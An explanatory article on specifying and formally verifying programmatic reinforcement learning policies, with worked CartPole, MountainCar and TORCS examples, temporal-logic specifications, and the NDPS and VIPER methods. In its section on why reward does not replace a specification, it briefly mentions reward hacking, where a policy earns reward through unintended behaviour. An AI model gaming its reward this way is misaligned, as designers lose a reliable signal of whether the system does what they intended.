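# Verifying That Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies Meet Their Specifications

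## Programmatic policies and what it means to meet a specification

A programmatic policy is a short program, formula or decision tree that a computer has learned by trial and error to control something, such as a car or a balancing robot. Most learned controllers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights with no individual meaning. Researchers turned to programs because they hoped that people could read them and that software could prove things about them. Showing that such a policy does what it should is different from showing that it scores well.

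### Reinforcement learning on a cart and a pole

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error in an environment. At each step, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one and returns a number, the reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard formal version, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function (also called the dynamics) that assigns a probability to each possible next state, given the current state and action. A policy, written π, maps states to actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward collected in it. The learning algorithm looks for a policy that maximizes expected return.

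The usual test case is CartPole, in which a pole is hinged to a cart on a frictionless track and the policy has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the documentation of a widely used implementation, defines the state as four numbers: the cart's position x, its velocity v, the pole's angle θ from the vertical and its angular velocity ω. The two actions are a fixed push to the left and a fixed push to the right, so the policy must push at every step and cannot vary the force. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle, or after 500 steps (200 in an older version).

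The dynamics are ordinary mechanics, cut into small time steps of length Δt:

```
x ← x + v·Δt        v ← v + a·Δt
θ ← θ + ω·Δt        ω ← ω + α·Δt
```

Here a is the cart's acceleration and α the pole's angular acceleration. Algorithms Books' *Cart-Pole* gives the latter as

```
α = (g sin θ − τ cos θ) / ( (ℓ/2) · (4/3 − μ cos² θ) )
```

where g is gravity, ℓ the pole's length, μ the pole's share of the total mass, and τ the horizontal push on cart and pole (including a term for the swing of the pole) divided by their combined mass. The sines and cosines will make trouble for proofs later on. There is no randomness in these equations, though. Chance enters only at the start, when the environment draws each of the four numbers uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05. After that a deterministic policy fixes the whole episode, and a policy that drops the pole from some start state will drop it from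 that state every time.

### The other test environments

MountainCar puts an underpowered car at the bottom of a valley, and the car has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum to climb the hill on the right. The state consists of the car's position x and velocity v. Apart from limits at the edges, Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* defines the physics with two equations. The new velocity is v + 0.001·(action − 1) − 0.0025·cos(3x), where actions 0, 1 and 2 mean left, coast and right, and the new position is x plus the new velocity. The engine's coefficient of 0.001 is less than half of gravity's 0.0025, so driving straight at the hill fails. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the episode stops at the goal or after 200 steps. A continuous version lets the policy choose how hard to accelerate.

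In the Atari game Pong, which Farama Foundation's *Pong* documents, the player moves the right paddle against a computer opponent, and the standard input is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, had no model of the game's dynamics, so they could not prove that a policy wins it. They instead wrote a toy version in which a wall replaces the opponent and five numbers describe the state: the ball's position and velocity, and the paddle's position.

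TORCS, The Open Racing Car Simulator, is a much larger system. Its physics engine models traction, aerodynamics and fuel consumption, according to *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013), the manual for a competition that runs on it. A driver program receives new sensor readings every 20 milliseconds of simulated time, including engine speed and TrackPos, which is 0 on the centre line of the track and ±1 at its edges. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used the simulator's practice mode, with one car alone on the track. They used 29 sensor inputs and two outputs, steering and acceleration.

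### What a programmatic policy looks like

A decision tree with three nodes, one test and two leaves, can already be a CartPole policy:

```
if ω > c:  push right
else:      push left
```

The variable ω and the constant c are only illustrative, but the tree's size is realistic. Bastani and colleagues extracted a three-node tree from a neural network for a variant of CartPole in which the cart must also move right, and the tree earned the maximum return. In larger trees, too, each inner node compares one state variable with one threshold, and each leaf specifies an action.

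A linear rule weighs several quantities in a single test. Verma and colleagues published this one for CartPole (in plainer notation here):

```
if (sum of recent cart positions) − ω > 0:  push left
else:                                       push right
```

A person can follow the rule. If the pole is swinging to the right fast enough, the cart moves right to get back underneath it. A reader can also see that the rule does not use the pole's angle. But nobody can tell from reading the rule how long the pole will stay up, and the average returns that the paper reports for its CartPole programs fall below the official pass mark.

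The next example involves a PID controller, which compares a sensor reading with a target value and computes its output from the difference, called the error. As Åström and Hägglund (2019) explain, the proportional term reacts to the present error, so a large error produces a large correction. The integral term adds up past errors, so even a small error produces a growing response if it persists. The derivative term extrapolates the error linearly, which weakens the correction when the error is already shrinking fast. Industry relies heavily on these controllers, and Åström and Hägglund make an "educated guess" that billions of new control loops appear each year.

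The acceleration program that Verma and colleagues' method found for TORCS switches between two PID controllers. They differ only in their target, so the program condenses to this:

```
if −0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001:  target = 0.44
else:                          target = 0.40

acceleration =  3.97 × (target − rpm now)
             +  0.01 × (sum of (target − rpm) over the last five readings)
             + 48.79 × (previous rpm − rpm now)
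```

The program reads two of the 29 sensors, TrackPos and the (scaled) engine speed, rpm. Suppose the car is on the centre line with the engine steady at 0.40. The proportional term is 3.97 × 0.04, or about 0.159, the integral term adds 0.002, and the derivative term is zero, so the car gets roughly 16% of full gas. If the engine speed had just risen from 0.39 to 0.40, the derivative term would be −0.49 and would outweigh the other two. The condition is also oddly narrow. On a track ten metres wide, a TrackPos between −0.001 and 0.001 means the car is within five millimetres of the centre line, so it probably spends little of a lap in that branch.

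### The case for programs, as a claim to be tested

Verma and colleagues argued in 2018 that neural networks are hard to interpret and hard to check for desired properties, which is a problem wherever a mistake is dangerous. The network in their own driving experiments had three layers of 600 nodes each, while the published tests of Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, had only covered networks up to 300 nodes wide. If the learner has to express its policy in a small high-level language instead, a person can read the result and existing program verification tools can analyse it symbolically. Verma and colleagues also expected that the language could rule out undesirable policies before the search begins and steer the learner towards rules that generalise.

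Bastani and colleagues made a similar case for decision trees in the same year. A tree can be as large as necessary for the task, so in principle it can represent a very complicated policy, yet its structure stays simple. If every leaf has a constant action, the tests divide the state space into boxes, and the policy takes the same action throughout each box. A verifier can then check the boxes one at a time, analyzing only the physics within each.

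Verma and colleagues themselves called the interpretability of programmatic policies a qualitative metric that experiments cannot easily demonstrate. Much of the field judges interpretability by a policy's form. Saulières, for example, classes a policy as inherently understandable when its form, such as a set of rules, a tree, an equation or a program, lets a person explain each decision by looking at it. But form is a weak guide for large programs. The tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted for Atari Pong has 769 nodes, and their controller for a simulated running robot has 9,757, too many for anyone to take in at a glance. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) links both readability and verifiability to the choice of language, and calls a group of learned programs more interpretable than networks only "intuitively".

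Two papers from May 2026 still leave the experiment with human readers to future work. *DiPRL* (2026) covers learning programs made of if-else branches. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), on learned scheduling rules, does at least state that a reader should be able to trace which branch applies and work out from the coefficients how much each input matters. Those two tasks would be a fair basis for a test.

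The claim about symbolic analysis is easier to test, because an attempted proof either succeeds or fails. A tool can prove some properties from the program alone, such as a bound on its output, but proving that the pole stays up requires analyzing the program together with the physics.

### The closed loop and three kinds of evidence

Policy and environment form a closed loop: the action changes the state, and the new state is the policy's next input. With deterministic dynamics f, the loop is the equation

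```
s(t+1) = f( s(t), π(s(t)) )
```

and safety is a property of this combined system. The same program may balance a short pole and drop a long one. Bastani and colleagues ran into this with toy Pong, where their tree missed the ball from certain starts; making the paddle one unit longer was enough to cure the fault, with the tree unchanged.

A specification is a statement about the loop that is either true or false. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, call a policy safe when

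```
for all s(0) in S₀ and all t ≤ n:  s(t) is in S_safe
```

S₀ is the start set, S_safe is the safe set, and n is the horizon, the number of steps the statement covers. In the CartPole study, the start set contains every state whose four variables all lie between −0.05 and 0.05. The safe set contains every state with the pole within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the center. The horizon is 200 steps.

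Now take three things that someone might report about a CartPole policy:

- Its average return is 495 out of 500.
- It broke no rule in 1,000 test episodes.
- It provably breaks no rule within 200 steps, from any state in the start set.

People often treat these as degrees of the same assurance. They are different kinds of statement.

A policy can have a high average return and still fail often. The 200-step version of CartPole counts as solved at a mean return of 195 over 100 consecutive episodes, so a policy that drops the pole at step 196 in every episode would pass. CartPole is a favorable case for using return as evidence, because the reward stops when the rule is broken. In the 500-step version, a perfect return of 500 in every episode means that none of those episodes contained a violation. In other tasks, the reward may not reflect the rule at all.

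A run of episodes without violations is evidence about the violation rate p, the probability that an episode drawn from the test distribution breaks the specification. If the draws are independent, the chance of N episodes in a row without a violation is (1 − p)^N. A policy that fails once in a thousand episodes therefore passes a 1,000-episode test 37% of the time. Failures can be much rarer than that. For one decision tree, König and colleagues found violations from 12 of 100 million sampled start states, and a 1,000-episode test would miss them about 9,999 times in 10,000. The violation rate also depends on how the start states are drawn, so a test using one distribution provides little evidence about the rate under another.

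A proof covers every state in the start set, which sampling cannot do because the set is a continuum. The verifier needs the dynamics f to produce a proof, and the result holds only for that f and the chosen horizon. For example, the CartPole proof of Bastani and colleagues covers ten steps, or 0.2 seconds at the usual time step, and relies on a linear approximation of the physics. Many verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. A "safe" result is therefore a proof, but an "unsafe" result may be a false alarm until someone finds a concrete episode that violates the specification.

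A proof of safety also does not imply that the policy is useful. In MountainCar, a car that always coasts will sway near the valley floor. It never breaks the rule "never go faster than 0.05", but it earns the worst possible return.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give sampling and proof. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) treats formal and probabilistic verification as two paradigms within one field, and further sorts methods by whether they cover a single step or many and by the strength of their guarantees. König and colleagues hold that no probabilistic guarantee is sufficient for safety-critical uses. That goes too far if the model of the environment is poor, because any error in f carries over into the proof, whereas episodes run on the real system need no model.

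## Writing a specification that can be checked

A property must be stated precisely before it can be tested or proved. The CartPole statement above has a start set, a safe set and a horizon. A complete specification also includes the assumptions about the environment and whether the property must hold in every episode or only with a stated probability.

### The parts of a specification

In the continuous version of MountainCar, König and colleagues use a start set that contains every position between −0.6 and −0.4, with a velocity of zero. A smaller start set makes the claim easier to prove but less useful. They note that earlier proofs for the same task started from only 15 to 30% of these positions.

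Some tasks need a goal set, which contains the states the system has to reach, instead of a safe set. For MountainCar, the goal set is every position from 0.45 upwards. The specification has a horizon of 200 steps, but the environment lets an episode run for 999, so a car that needs 300 steps to climb the hill succeeds in the environment and fails the specification.

Assumptions about the environment are easy to overlook. For their toy version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues assumed that the ball always moves vertically by at least one unit per step. The field is 20 units high, so the ball must come back within 40 steps, which gave them a finite horizon to check. The proof does not cover a ball that moves almost sideways, which could take arbitrarily long to return.

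The last part of a specification is the strength of its claim. It can require that the property always hold, or it can be probabilistic and require, for example, that the property hold in at least 99.9% of episodes. *SENTIL* (2026), a tool for checking probabilistic specifications, estimates this share from sampled episodes and computes a Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions. After 1,000 episodes without a violation, the 95% interval runs from 0.996 to 1. This supports a requirement of 99% but not 99.9%, which would take 3,838 episodes without a violation. For a deterministic CartPole policy, the probability is the share of the start set from which the policy succeeds.

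### Properties of a single decision

Some properties concern only the policy's choice at one step. Let X be a set of inputs, and let ‖s − s′‖ be the largest difference between s and s′ in any one variable.

```
action bound:      for all s in X:               a_min ≤ π(s) ≤ a_max
smoothness:        for all s, s′ in X:           |π(s) − π(s′)| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖
local robustness:  for all s with ‖s − s₀‖ ≤ ε:  π(s) = π(s₀)
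```

The TORCS acceleration program from the previous section illustrates the first two. Suppose the action bound is that acceleration never exceeds 1 (full gas). When the car is off the centre line and the engine-speed reading is steady at zero, the program outputs 3.97 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 2.0, or about 1.6. This violates the bound, so either the program needs a limiter or X has to exclude such low readings.

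Smoothness requires that a small change in the input change the action by at most L times as much. Within one branch of the program, L is about 53 for the current engine-speed reading, because the three coefficients on that reading add up to 52.77. A sensor error of 0.01 can move the accelerator by about half its range. Where the program switches branches, the target jumps by 0.04 and the output by 0.16, however small the change in the car's position, so no value of L works for the whole program. A CartPole tree has the same problem because its only actions are a full push left and a full push right.

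Local robustness requires the action to stay the same under small disturbances of a given state s₀. For example, the tree that pushes right when ω > c will still push right at a state where ω is 0.03 above c if the disturbance is smaller than 0.03. This tolerance shrinks to zero as the state approaches the threshold, so no policy that switches between two actions is robust everywhere. Bastani and colleagues studied this property mainly because a tool can check it without knowing the dynamics.

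One-step properties can matter for safety. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead, whose policy must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading within the noise limits. But they also warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors compound. In an extreme case, a CartPole policy that always pushes right respects the action bound and is perfectly smooth and robust, but it still drops the pole.

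### Properties of a whole run

Multi-step properties concern the closed loop, so checking them requires the dynamics or runs of the system.

```
invariance:            for all s(0) in S₀, for all t ≤ n:    s(t) is in S_safe
bounded reachability:  for all s(0) in S₀, for some t ≤ n:   s(t) is in S_goal
stability:             for all s(0) in U:                    s(t) → 0 as t → ∞
```

CartPole's safety rule is an invariance property, and reaching the hilltop in MountainCar is a bounded reachability property. Reachability does not constrain what happens afterwards, so the car may roll back down. In the stability formula, 0 stands for the target state, such as a motionless cart in the centre with the pole upright. U is the region of attraction, the set of start states from which the system converges to that target.

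A test can refute invariance by reaching a single unsafe state, and bounded reachability by reaching the horizon without touching the goal. A finite run cannot normally prove or refute stability, because stability concerns behavior in the limit. Stability also does not suit every task. Bastani and colleagues could not use it to specify that the cart should keep moving right, because the cart never comes to rest.

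### Temporal logic and robustness values

Requirements about the order of events quickly become awkward in this notation. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli proposed in 1977, starts from statements that are true or false at each step and adds operators for time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, set out the main ones:

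- X p: p holds at the next step.
- F p: p holds now or at some later step.
- G p: p holds now and at every later step.
- p U q: q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before that.

Invariance is then G safe, and reachability is F goal. The operators also combine. G F p means that p keeps recurring, as in a patrol, while F G p means that p holds forever from some point on, as in settling down. A rule that every request gets a response is G(request ⇒ F response), where ⇒ means "implies".

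Signal temporal logic (STL), from Maler and Nickovic in 2004, replaces the true-or-false statements with inequalities on real-valued signals and attaches time limits to the operators. G[0,200](θ ≤ 12), for example, requires the angle to stay at or below 12 for 200 steps. STL also gives each formula a robustness value, ρ, which measures the margin by which a trace satisfies or violates it. (This is a different notion from local robustness, despite the name.) The calculation needs only a few rules:

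```
ρ(μ ≥ 0)    =  the value of μ at that step
ρ(not φ)    =  −ρ(φ)
ρ(φ and ψ)  =  the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
ρ(G φ)      =  the minimum of ρ(φ) over the interval
ρ(F φ)      =  the maximum of ρ(φ) over the interval
```

Here is an invented trace of five steps:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole angle θ, degrees | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Margin for θ ≤ 12, i.e. 12 − θ | 10 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
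| Margin for θ ≤ 2, i.e. 2 − θ | 0 | −3 | −7 | −4 | 1 |

The value of "the angle always stays within 12 degrees" is the minimum of the second row, 3, which means the pole was three degrees from a violation at its closest. If the angle at step 2 had been 13, the value would be −1. The value of "the angle is at some point within 2 degrees" is the maximum of the third row, 1. Requiring both gives the smaller of the two values, 1.

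The requirement "the pole eventually settles within 2 degrees" is written F G(θ ≤ 2). The inner G gives −7, −7, −7, −4 and 1 when evaluated from steps 0 to 4, and the maximum is again 1, so the trace satisfies the formula, but only because of its last reading. This happens because an interval that runs past the end of a finite trace stops at the end, a convention that *ScanSTL* (2026) sets out. A specification meant to give evidence of settling should require a minimum duration, and the recording should be long enough to observe it.

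The choice of units also affects which margin looks critical. If the pole has 3 degrees to spare and the cart has 0.4 units, the combined value is 0.4, so the cart looks critical. In radians the pole's margin is 0.052, so the pole looks critical instead. Dividing each margin by its own limit removes this dependence on units, giving 0.25 for the pole and 0.17 for the cart.

A robustness value describes one trace. A positive value means the trace satisfied the formula, and a small positive value means it came close to violating the formula, which a pass/fail result would not show. A policy meets the specification only if the formula holds on the trace from every start state.

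### CartPole in full

With these pieces, the specification that König and colleagues verify can be written out:

```
start set S₀:  x, v, θ and ω each between −0.05 and 0.05
safe set:      |x| ≤ 2.4  and  |θ| ≤ 0.2094 radians (12 degrees)
horizon:       200 steps of 0.02 seconds, or 4 seconds
environment:   the simulator's deterministic equations, without noise
strength:      every start state, without exception

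for all s(0) in S₀:   G[0,200] ( |x| ≤ 2.4  and  |θ| ≤ 0.2094 )
```

The angle in the start set is in radians, so the pole may begin almost 3 degrees off vertical, a quarter of the way to the limit. The rounded limit of 0.2094 is slightly stricter than 12 degrees, so a proof for the rounded limit also covers the 12-degree limit.

The safe set places no limit on the velocities, so a pole at 11.9 degrees swinging outwards at 1 radian per second counts as safe. One step later it will be at 13 degrees whatever the policy does, because the simulator updates the angle from the old velocity. Since some safe states lead to unsafe ones under any policy, a proof has to follow the states forward in time or find a smaller set that the system never leaves.

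Two papers can both claim a safe cart-pole policy and mean different things by "safe." Bastani and colleagues used the same start set but limited only the pole's angle, because their cart had to move right. They originally stated the property for an infinite horizon but compromised on ten steps.

### Why reward does not replace a specification

Good episodes can offset bad ones in an average return, but a single violation is enough to break a specification that must always hold. The reward may also omit part of what the designer wants. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) cite reward hacking, where a policy earns reward through unintended behaviour, and add that rewards are a poor way to express tasks with several stages.

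Bastani and colleagues encountered an omission of this kind in 2018. They trained a neural network to balance the pole, without the instruction to move right, and used their method, VIPER, to extract a decision tree from it. The tree earned a perfect reward of 200, but when they tried to verify stability, they found that neither the tree nor the network was stable. The reward depended only on keeping the pole above a certain height, so a policy that let the pole wobble for all 200 steps earned as much as one that brought it to rest.

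They then trained another tree with a different teacher policy, a classical controller whose design guarantees stability for a linear approximation of the physics. The new tree also had three nodes and earned the same return as the first, 200. This time they could prove stability, for a polynomial approximation of the dynamics, from every state whose four variables lie within 0.03 of zero. That region is about 13% of the usual start set by volume.

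The reward is probably only part of the explanation, because the second tree could also vary its force, while the first could only push left or right at full strength. With fixed time steps, each full-strength push changes the cart's speed by a similar amount, so the speed cannot converge to zero. No policy restricted to those two actions could have been stable under the definition above, whatever its reward.

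### How specifications go wrong

In that case, the formula is consistent, but no policy with the available actions satisfies it. A formula can also be impossible to satisfy as written. The cart-pole property published by Bastani and colleagues joins "the start state is in S₀" and "the pole stays up" with "and", where it needs "implies". Taken literally, the property fails for any state outside S₀, so no controller could be proved correct. Their solver did find a proof, so the code presumably contained the implication.

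The opposite error is more dangerous, because everything passes. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people to formalise a requirement that a car, at some point in the first 30 seconds, exceeds a speed of 100 and stays above it for 20 seconds. A respondent with a background in formal logic wrote the first of these formulas; the second is correct:

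```
written:   F[0,30] ( v > 100  ⇒  G[0,20] (v > 100) )
intended:  F[0,30]   G[0,20] (v > 100)
```

The written formula is true of every car, including a parked one. An implication holds whenever its condition is false, so a single moment at or below 100 in the first 30 seconds satisfies the formula. If the car stays above 100 throughout, the formula holds at time zero.

A specification can also be vacuous, meaning that part of it has no effect on the result. Sometimes the system is the cause. The rule "whenever another car is within ten metres, brake within a second" holds for every policy in TORCS practice mode because there is no other car. Dokhanchi and colleagues detect such cases by also checking whether the triggering condition ever occurs. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) applies the idea to learned policies to determine which clauses of a specification were relevant to the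 behaviour. In its grid-world example, two paths are equally successful but give opposite results when checked for vacuity.

Some of this checking can be done without a system. Dokhanchi and colleagues ran an automatic debugger on 87 specifications that people had built with a graphical tool. It found 19 faulty ones, of which five were always true or never true, nine contained a redundant clause and five were vacuous. The other 68 are not necessarily right, because the debugger catches only faults of logic, and a logically sound formula can still express the wrong requirement.

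In a tutorial by Tumova and colleagues, a robot must avoid an epoxy floor, but the formula includes "not G epoxy". This only rules out the robot being on the epoxy at every step, so stepping off once is enough to satisfy it. The requirement that the robot is never on the epoxy is written "G not epoxy". The printed formula is neither contradictory nor always true, but it is far too weak.

Careful reading does not reliably catch such mistakes. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether STL specifications guaranteed that a robot team would win a grid version of capture the flag. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that it allowed a loss. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved every one would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve specifications,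 and they were wrong more often than right about those that allowed a loss. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but participants were almost equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Showing the specification as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference, which suggests that a tree format does not by itself ensure readability. However, most participants were not specialists, and judging what a specification permits is harder than following one decision.

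Language models can do some of the translation from English. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models translated most of a benchmark nearly perfectly, especially requirements with a clear trigger and response. But on one requirement, they often wrote the implication backwards. Reversing "if there is an obstacle, brake" gives "if braking, there is an obstacle", which a car that never brakes would satisfy.

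A more promising check is to show people example traces of behaviour instead of formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a learner that proposes traces and infers the formula from the user's labels, with optional questions in plain language. Its worked example, about a delivery robot, uses a simulated user, so it does not show how well real people would label the traces. Even without such a learner, an engineer can write a few traces that should pass and a few that should fail, and evaluate the formula on both.

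### Automatic refinement

A specification can be correct and still give a learning algorithm too little guidance. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, built a system, AutoSpec, for this problem. It works on tasks such as "reach A, then B or C, while avoiding D", and represents each one as a graph. The nodes are sets of states, and each edge is a smaller task: get from one set to the next without leaving a safe region. The learner trains a policy for each edge. If an edge's success rate is too low, AutoSpec examines sampled trajectories and tries four changes in turn:

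- SeqRefine shrinks the target to the part that trajectories actually reached, and cuts areas around past failures out of the safe region.
- AddRefine inserts a waypoint near the midpoints of successful trajectories.
- PastRefine separates start states that led to success from those that led to failure, and keeps the successful side.
- OrRefine adds a detour through another node of the graph.

All four make the task stricter or more detailed. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any trajectory satisfying the refined specification also satisfies the original, so a refinement cannot drop a requirement. This guarantee does not help when the original expresses the wrong requirement, since AutoSpec learns from what the policy achieved and has no information about what the user meant.

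AutoSpec raised success rates substantially in small grid worlds designed around particular faults. In one, the goal region included a blocked room that trapped the agent, and removing that room from the region raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. In another, adding a waypoint to a long route raised it from 20% to 90%. On a harder task with 100 rooms, the rate rose from near zero to about 60%, and with randomised layouts from about 20% to about 60%. These figures are estimates from sampled episodes, not proofs, and the whole-task rates remain far below the 99% threshold that the experiments deliberately set. AutoSpec also depends on the underlying learner. With a second algorithm, which spread its exploration over all edges at once, some edges produced no successful trajectories for AutoSpec to use in refining the specification.

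PastRefine's rise from 40% to 80% calls for more caution because part of the gain comes from discarding start states from which the policy could not reach the goal. The theorem still holds because it concerns individual trajectories, but the higher rate applies to a smaller set of start states. A user whose system can start in the discarded states still has no working policy for them.

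## Learning a policy in a form that can be checked

Anyone who wants to prove that a learned policy meets its specification has to choose the policy language, the set of programs that the learner may produce, before training starts. Finding a good program in that set is harder than training a neural network. A small change to a network's weights changes its output only slightly, so a training algorithm can repeatedly adjust the weights in the direction that raises the return. Changing which sensor an if-statement reads, or adding a second if-statement, is a discrete change that can't be made through such small adjustments.

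None of the methods below uses the specification itself. They pursue a high return or close agreement with a teacher policy, and they deliver a policy that a verifier can process but that may still fail. (A verifier's counterexamples can also feed back into training, as a way of repairing failures.)

### Choosing a policy language

*Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon, 2024) describes the choice of language as a compromise. The language should be rich enough to express optimal policies, but simple enough that people can read the programs, tools can verify them and an algorithm can learn them. The earlier work it surveys combines decision trees, PID controllers and finite state machines.

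A decision tree is axis-aligned if each test involves only one variable. Such tests divide a box of states into smaller boxes, so König and colleagues point out that a verifier that tracks boxes can apply the policy exactly. It has to approximate only the physics.

Large trees still take a lot of computation to verify. A tree with L leaves can split each box into as many as L pieces at every step, so a proof over n steps may have to follow L^n boxes. A three-node tree has two leaves and could produce 1,024 boxes after ten steps. A tree as large as the 769-node Pong policy has 385 leaves and could produce 148,225 boxes after only two. These are worst cases, since a small box usually touches few leaves, but every extra leaf can add to the work.

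Axis-aligned tests can also cost return. In CartPole, the right push depends on the pole's angle and angular velocity together, because a leaning pole that is already swinging back needs different treatment from one that is still falling. The boundary between "push left" and "push right" runs diagonally through the state space, and single-variable tests can only approximate it with a staircase. A test that weighs all the variables at once avoids this. *DiPRL* gives the following learned program, which earns the full 500 on CartPole:

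```
if −0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6θ − 2.3ω > 0:  push left
else:                                        push right
```

With the other variables at zero, the program pushes left once the pole leans more than about 0.024 radians to the left. If a pole at that angle is swinging back to the right at 0.1 radians per second, the sum is about −0.23 and the program pushes right. The proof becomes harder, however, because a sloping line cuts a box into pieces that are not boxes. A box-based verifier has to enclose each piece in a larger box, which makes false alarms more likely. Other shapes or an SMT solver can represent the pieces exactly, but they usually take more computation.

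For TORCS, Verma and colleagues used a sketch, a partial program whose blanks the learner fills in. It allows any number of PID controllers with conditions for switching between them:

```
controller  C = c₁·(proportional) + c₂·(integral) + c₃·(derivative)
condition   B = (c₀ + c₁·sensor₁ + … + cₘ·sensorₘ > 0)  |  B and B  |  B or B
program     E = C  |  if B then E else E
```

The vertical bars separate alternatives, and the learner has to find both the structure and the constants. Within one branch, the output varies smoothly with the sensor readings, which suits steering and acceleration. But the integral term adds up the last five readings, so the action depends on more than the current state. A proof about the closed loop has to treat the stored readings as additional state variables. The if-statements contributed little in these experiments, saving 0.04 seconds per lap on one track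 and about six seconds on the other compared with a single PID controller.

A finite state machine also has memory. It is always in one of a few modes, each with its own rule for choosing actions, and it has conditions for switching modes. Shabadi and colleagues use a two-dimensional grid world to show why memory can help. The shortest path crosses the same triangular region twice, first moving right and later moving left, so a policy with one action per region cannot follow it. They designed a language of loops, each of which pursues one subgoal until the agent reaches it, and proved that the language contains a shortest-path program of bounded size for the grid worlds they study. A verifier has to track the current loop or mode as well as the physical state, which multiplies the number of cases to check.

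General-purpose code can express all of these policies, but no tool can decide every interesting property of arbitrary code. In practice, verification depends on restricting the program to a subset that tools can analyze, such as if-statements and arithmetic without open-ended loops.

### Searching for a program that imitates a network

In 2018, Verma and colleagues tried searching directly for programs with a high return, but the return changed too irregularly from one program to the next to guide the search. Their alternative, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), first trains a neural network with ordinary reinforcement learning and then searches for a program that behaves like it:

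1. Run the neural teacher and record what it observed and did.
2. Build a pool of programs that roughly match these records, simulate them all, and start from the one with the highest return.
3. Run the current program, record the observations it encounters, and add the teacher's action for each.
4. Create templates that resemble the current program. To do this, turn its constants into unknowns, delete some of its parts, and regrow them from the sketch's grammar, trying short versions first.
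5. Fit the unknown constants in each template and keep the program closest to the teacher.
6. Simulate the new program, and return to step 3 unless the return has stopped improving.

The distance in step 5 is the sum of the differences between the two policies' actions over the recorded histories H:

```
distance = Σ over h in H of ‖ program(h) − teacher(h) ‖
```

Step 3 matters because a program's mistakes take it to places where the teacher never goes. A half-finished steering program may drive towards a wall, and records of the teacher's clean laps don't show what to do there. In the TORCS experiments, twelve hours of searching without this step found no program that could finish a lap. The search also failed without the sketch. Without a teacher, it produced a working program only for the easier track, and that program took twice as long per lap.

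Verma and colleagues tried two ways of fitting the constants. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of how the distance depends on the constants and uses it to choose the next values to try. The alternative turns each recorded history into a constraint, "the program's action must match the teacher's to within a fixed error", and a solver looks for constants that satisfy as many weighted constraints as possible. The solver did much better on tasks with two or three possible actions, but it did not scale to continuous ones:

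| Average return | CartPole (200 steps) | MountainCar | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 197.5 | −84.7 | −63.2 |
| NDPS with constraint solving | 183.2 | −108.1 | −84.2 |
| NDPS with Bayesian optimisation | 143.2 | −143.9 | −127.2 |
| Official pass mark | 195 | −110 | none |

Acrobot is a two-link pendulum that has to swing its free end above a given height. On MountainCar, whether the program passed depended on the method used to fit its constants. Program length probably doesn't explain the shortfall on CartPole either, since the program from *DiPRL* quoted above also has a single if-statement and balances the pole for 500 steps. The rule that NDPS produced ignores the pole's angle.

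### VIPER and the states that matter

Bastani and colleagues addressed the same problem for decision trees in the same year. VIPER builds on DAgger, an imitation method from 2011 that also inspired step 3 of NDPS. DAgger trains a policy on the teacher's choices, runs that policy, adds the teacher's choices for every state it visited, and retrains on everything collected so far. VIPER adds a weighting step:

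1. Run the current policy for M episodes (in the first round, this is the teacher) and label every visited state with the teacher's action.
2. Add these examples to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from the data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a decision tree to this set with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm.

After N rounds, VIPER returns the best of the trees. The weight of a state is

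```
weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)
```

Here Q(s, a) is the teacher's expected return after taking action a in state s and then following its own policy, and V(s) is its expected return from following its policy from s. The weight is therefore the return lost by taking the worst action in that state. Suppose the pole is upright and almost still, and the teacher's expected return is 150 points after a push to the right and 149 after a push to the left. The weight is then 1. If the pole is about to fall, the returns might be 150 and 3, for a weight of 147. VIPER would then draw the second state 147 times as often, so the tree learner uses more of its splits to choose the right action there.

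Counting how often a policy agrees with the teacher can favour the wrong policy, as Bastani and colleagues show in an example set in a corridor. The teacher walks left and turns off just before the end to collect a large reward. A policy that always moves left agrees with the teacher at every step except that turn, yet earns nothing. A policy that always moves right reaches a reward nearly as large at the other end, even though it disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere.

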